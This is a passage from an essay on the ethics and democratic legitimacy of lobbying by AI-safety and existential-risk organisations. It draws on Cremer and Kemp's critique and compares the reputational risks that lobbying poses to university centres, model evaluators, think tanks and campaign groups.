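This matters more because people disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, because it would never reach its full potential. Someone who accepts that definition has a strong reason not to halt technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord's *The Precipice* calls AI the largest risk but recommends research on making it safe rather than a moratorium, and that *Future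 Proof* gave the same advice to the British government.

The criticism applies better to those books than to most recent bills. A legislator can support DNA screening or incident reporting simply to protect her constituents' lives. Some campaigners now want to ban superintelligence, an option that Cremer and Kemp thought the field had dismissed too quickly. Their objection to how the field chooses its priorities is harder to answer, because a few funders still strongly influence which bills get professional support.

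Defenders can reply that the groups speak for people whom politics neglects. Suppose a rule would cost one company $100 million and give each of 330 million Americans $1 worth of safety. The public would gain $330 million in total, but the company would have far more reason to hire a lobbyist than any citizen with $1 at stake. Future generations have even less influence, because they can't vote, donate or complain.

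Future generations can't speak for themselves, which is a good reason for someone to lobby on their behalf, but it does not show what that person should ask for. An AI company can also claim to speak for future generations, who might want cures for diseases as soon as possible, and future generations can't contradict either side. For much the same reason, some of the advocates Bliss interviewed refused to say that they represented future people.

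A better defence is that elected legislators make the law and can refuse lobbyists. A bill also usually goes through hearings and votes at which opponents can object. By this standard, openly lobbying for a statute is more democratic than privately advising officials or asking a president for an executive order. The defence is weaker when the lobbying organisation's donors are anonymous.

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to examine the field's policy recommendations in deliberative assemblies before governments adopt them. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups make fewer mistakes than uniform groups of experts. They also expect such assemblies to block extreme measures, since few people would sacrifice lives today for a slightly better chance of a distant utopia.

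Before lobbying for a bill, a research organisation could pay for a citizens' assembly on the draft and promise to publish the verdict. The organisers would still influence the result through their choice of witnesses and questions, and future people would not be represented. An assembly might be no more lenient towards industry than the organisation's lobbyists. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping new policies, and Cremer and Kemp note that many experts find the public too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms.

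### What each kind of organisation stands to lose

| Organisation | What it depends on | Main risk from lobbying | Safer ways to influence a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | A reputation for independent research | Its other research looks partisan | Balanced studies; evidence from individual academics |
| Technical evaluator | Trust in its tests; access to companies' models | Its results seem to serve a bill or its own business | Explaining what tests can and cannot detect |
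| Think tank | Access to officials from more than one party | One side stops listening | Comparing options and drafting text for any office that asks |
| Campaign group | Committed supporters and a clear demand | It exaggerates, or keeps an outdated demand | Relying on research it does not control |

Technical evaluators probably have the most to lose from lobbying. They test whether AI models have dangerous abilities, and their reports are useful only if companies, officials and the public all believe them. If they lobby for compulsory audits, they are also asking Congress to create demand for their own services. But they know better than almost anyone whether a testing clause would work, and if they stay silent, companies may write the clause instead. Answering a committee's written questions is a reasonable compromise, and US tax rules do not count it as lobbying.

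Lobbying by members of a university centre can also harm colleagues who never agreed to the campaign. A historian of pandemics may lose a government contact because a colleague attacked a minister's AI bill. Academics can reduce this risk by speaking as individuals, as Price did in his separate submission to the Commons inquiry in 2016.

A think tank that lobbies may lose access to policymakers, depending on the bill. DNA screening has sponsors in both parties, so supporting it should reduce access only slightly. Taking sides on preemption could reduce it much more. A think tank whose influence already depends on one party has less to lose, but it should not present itself as neutral.

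Lobbying does little harm to a campaign group's reputation, because the group exists to take sides. But its mistakes can damage other organisations. If it makes a false claim about an AI model, journalists may find that one of its donors also funds an organisation that evaluates such models. The evaluator will then have to defend its independence in a dispute it had no part in.
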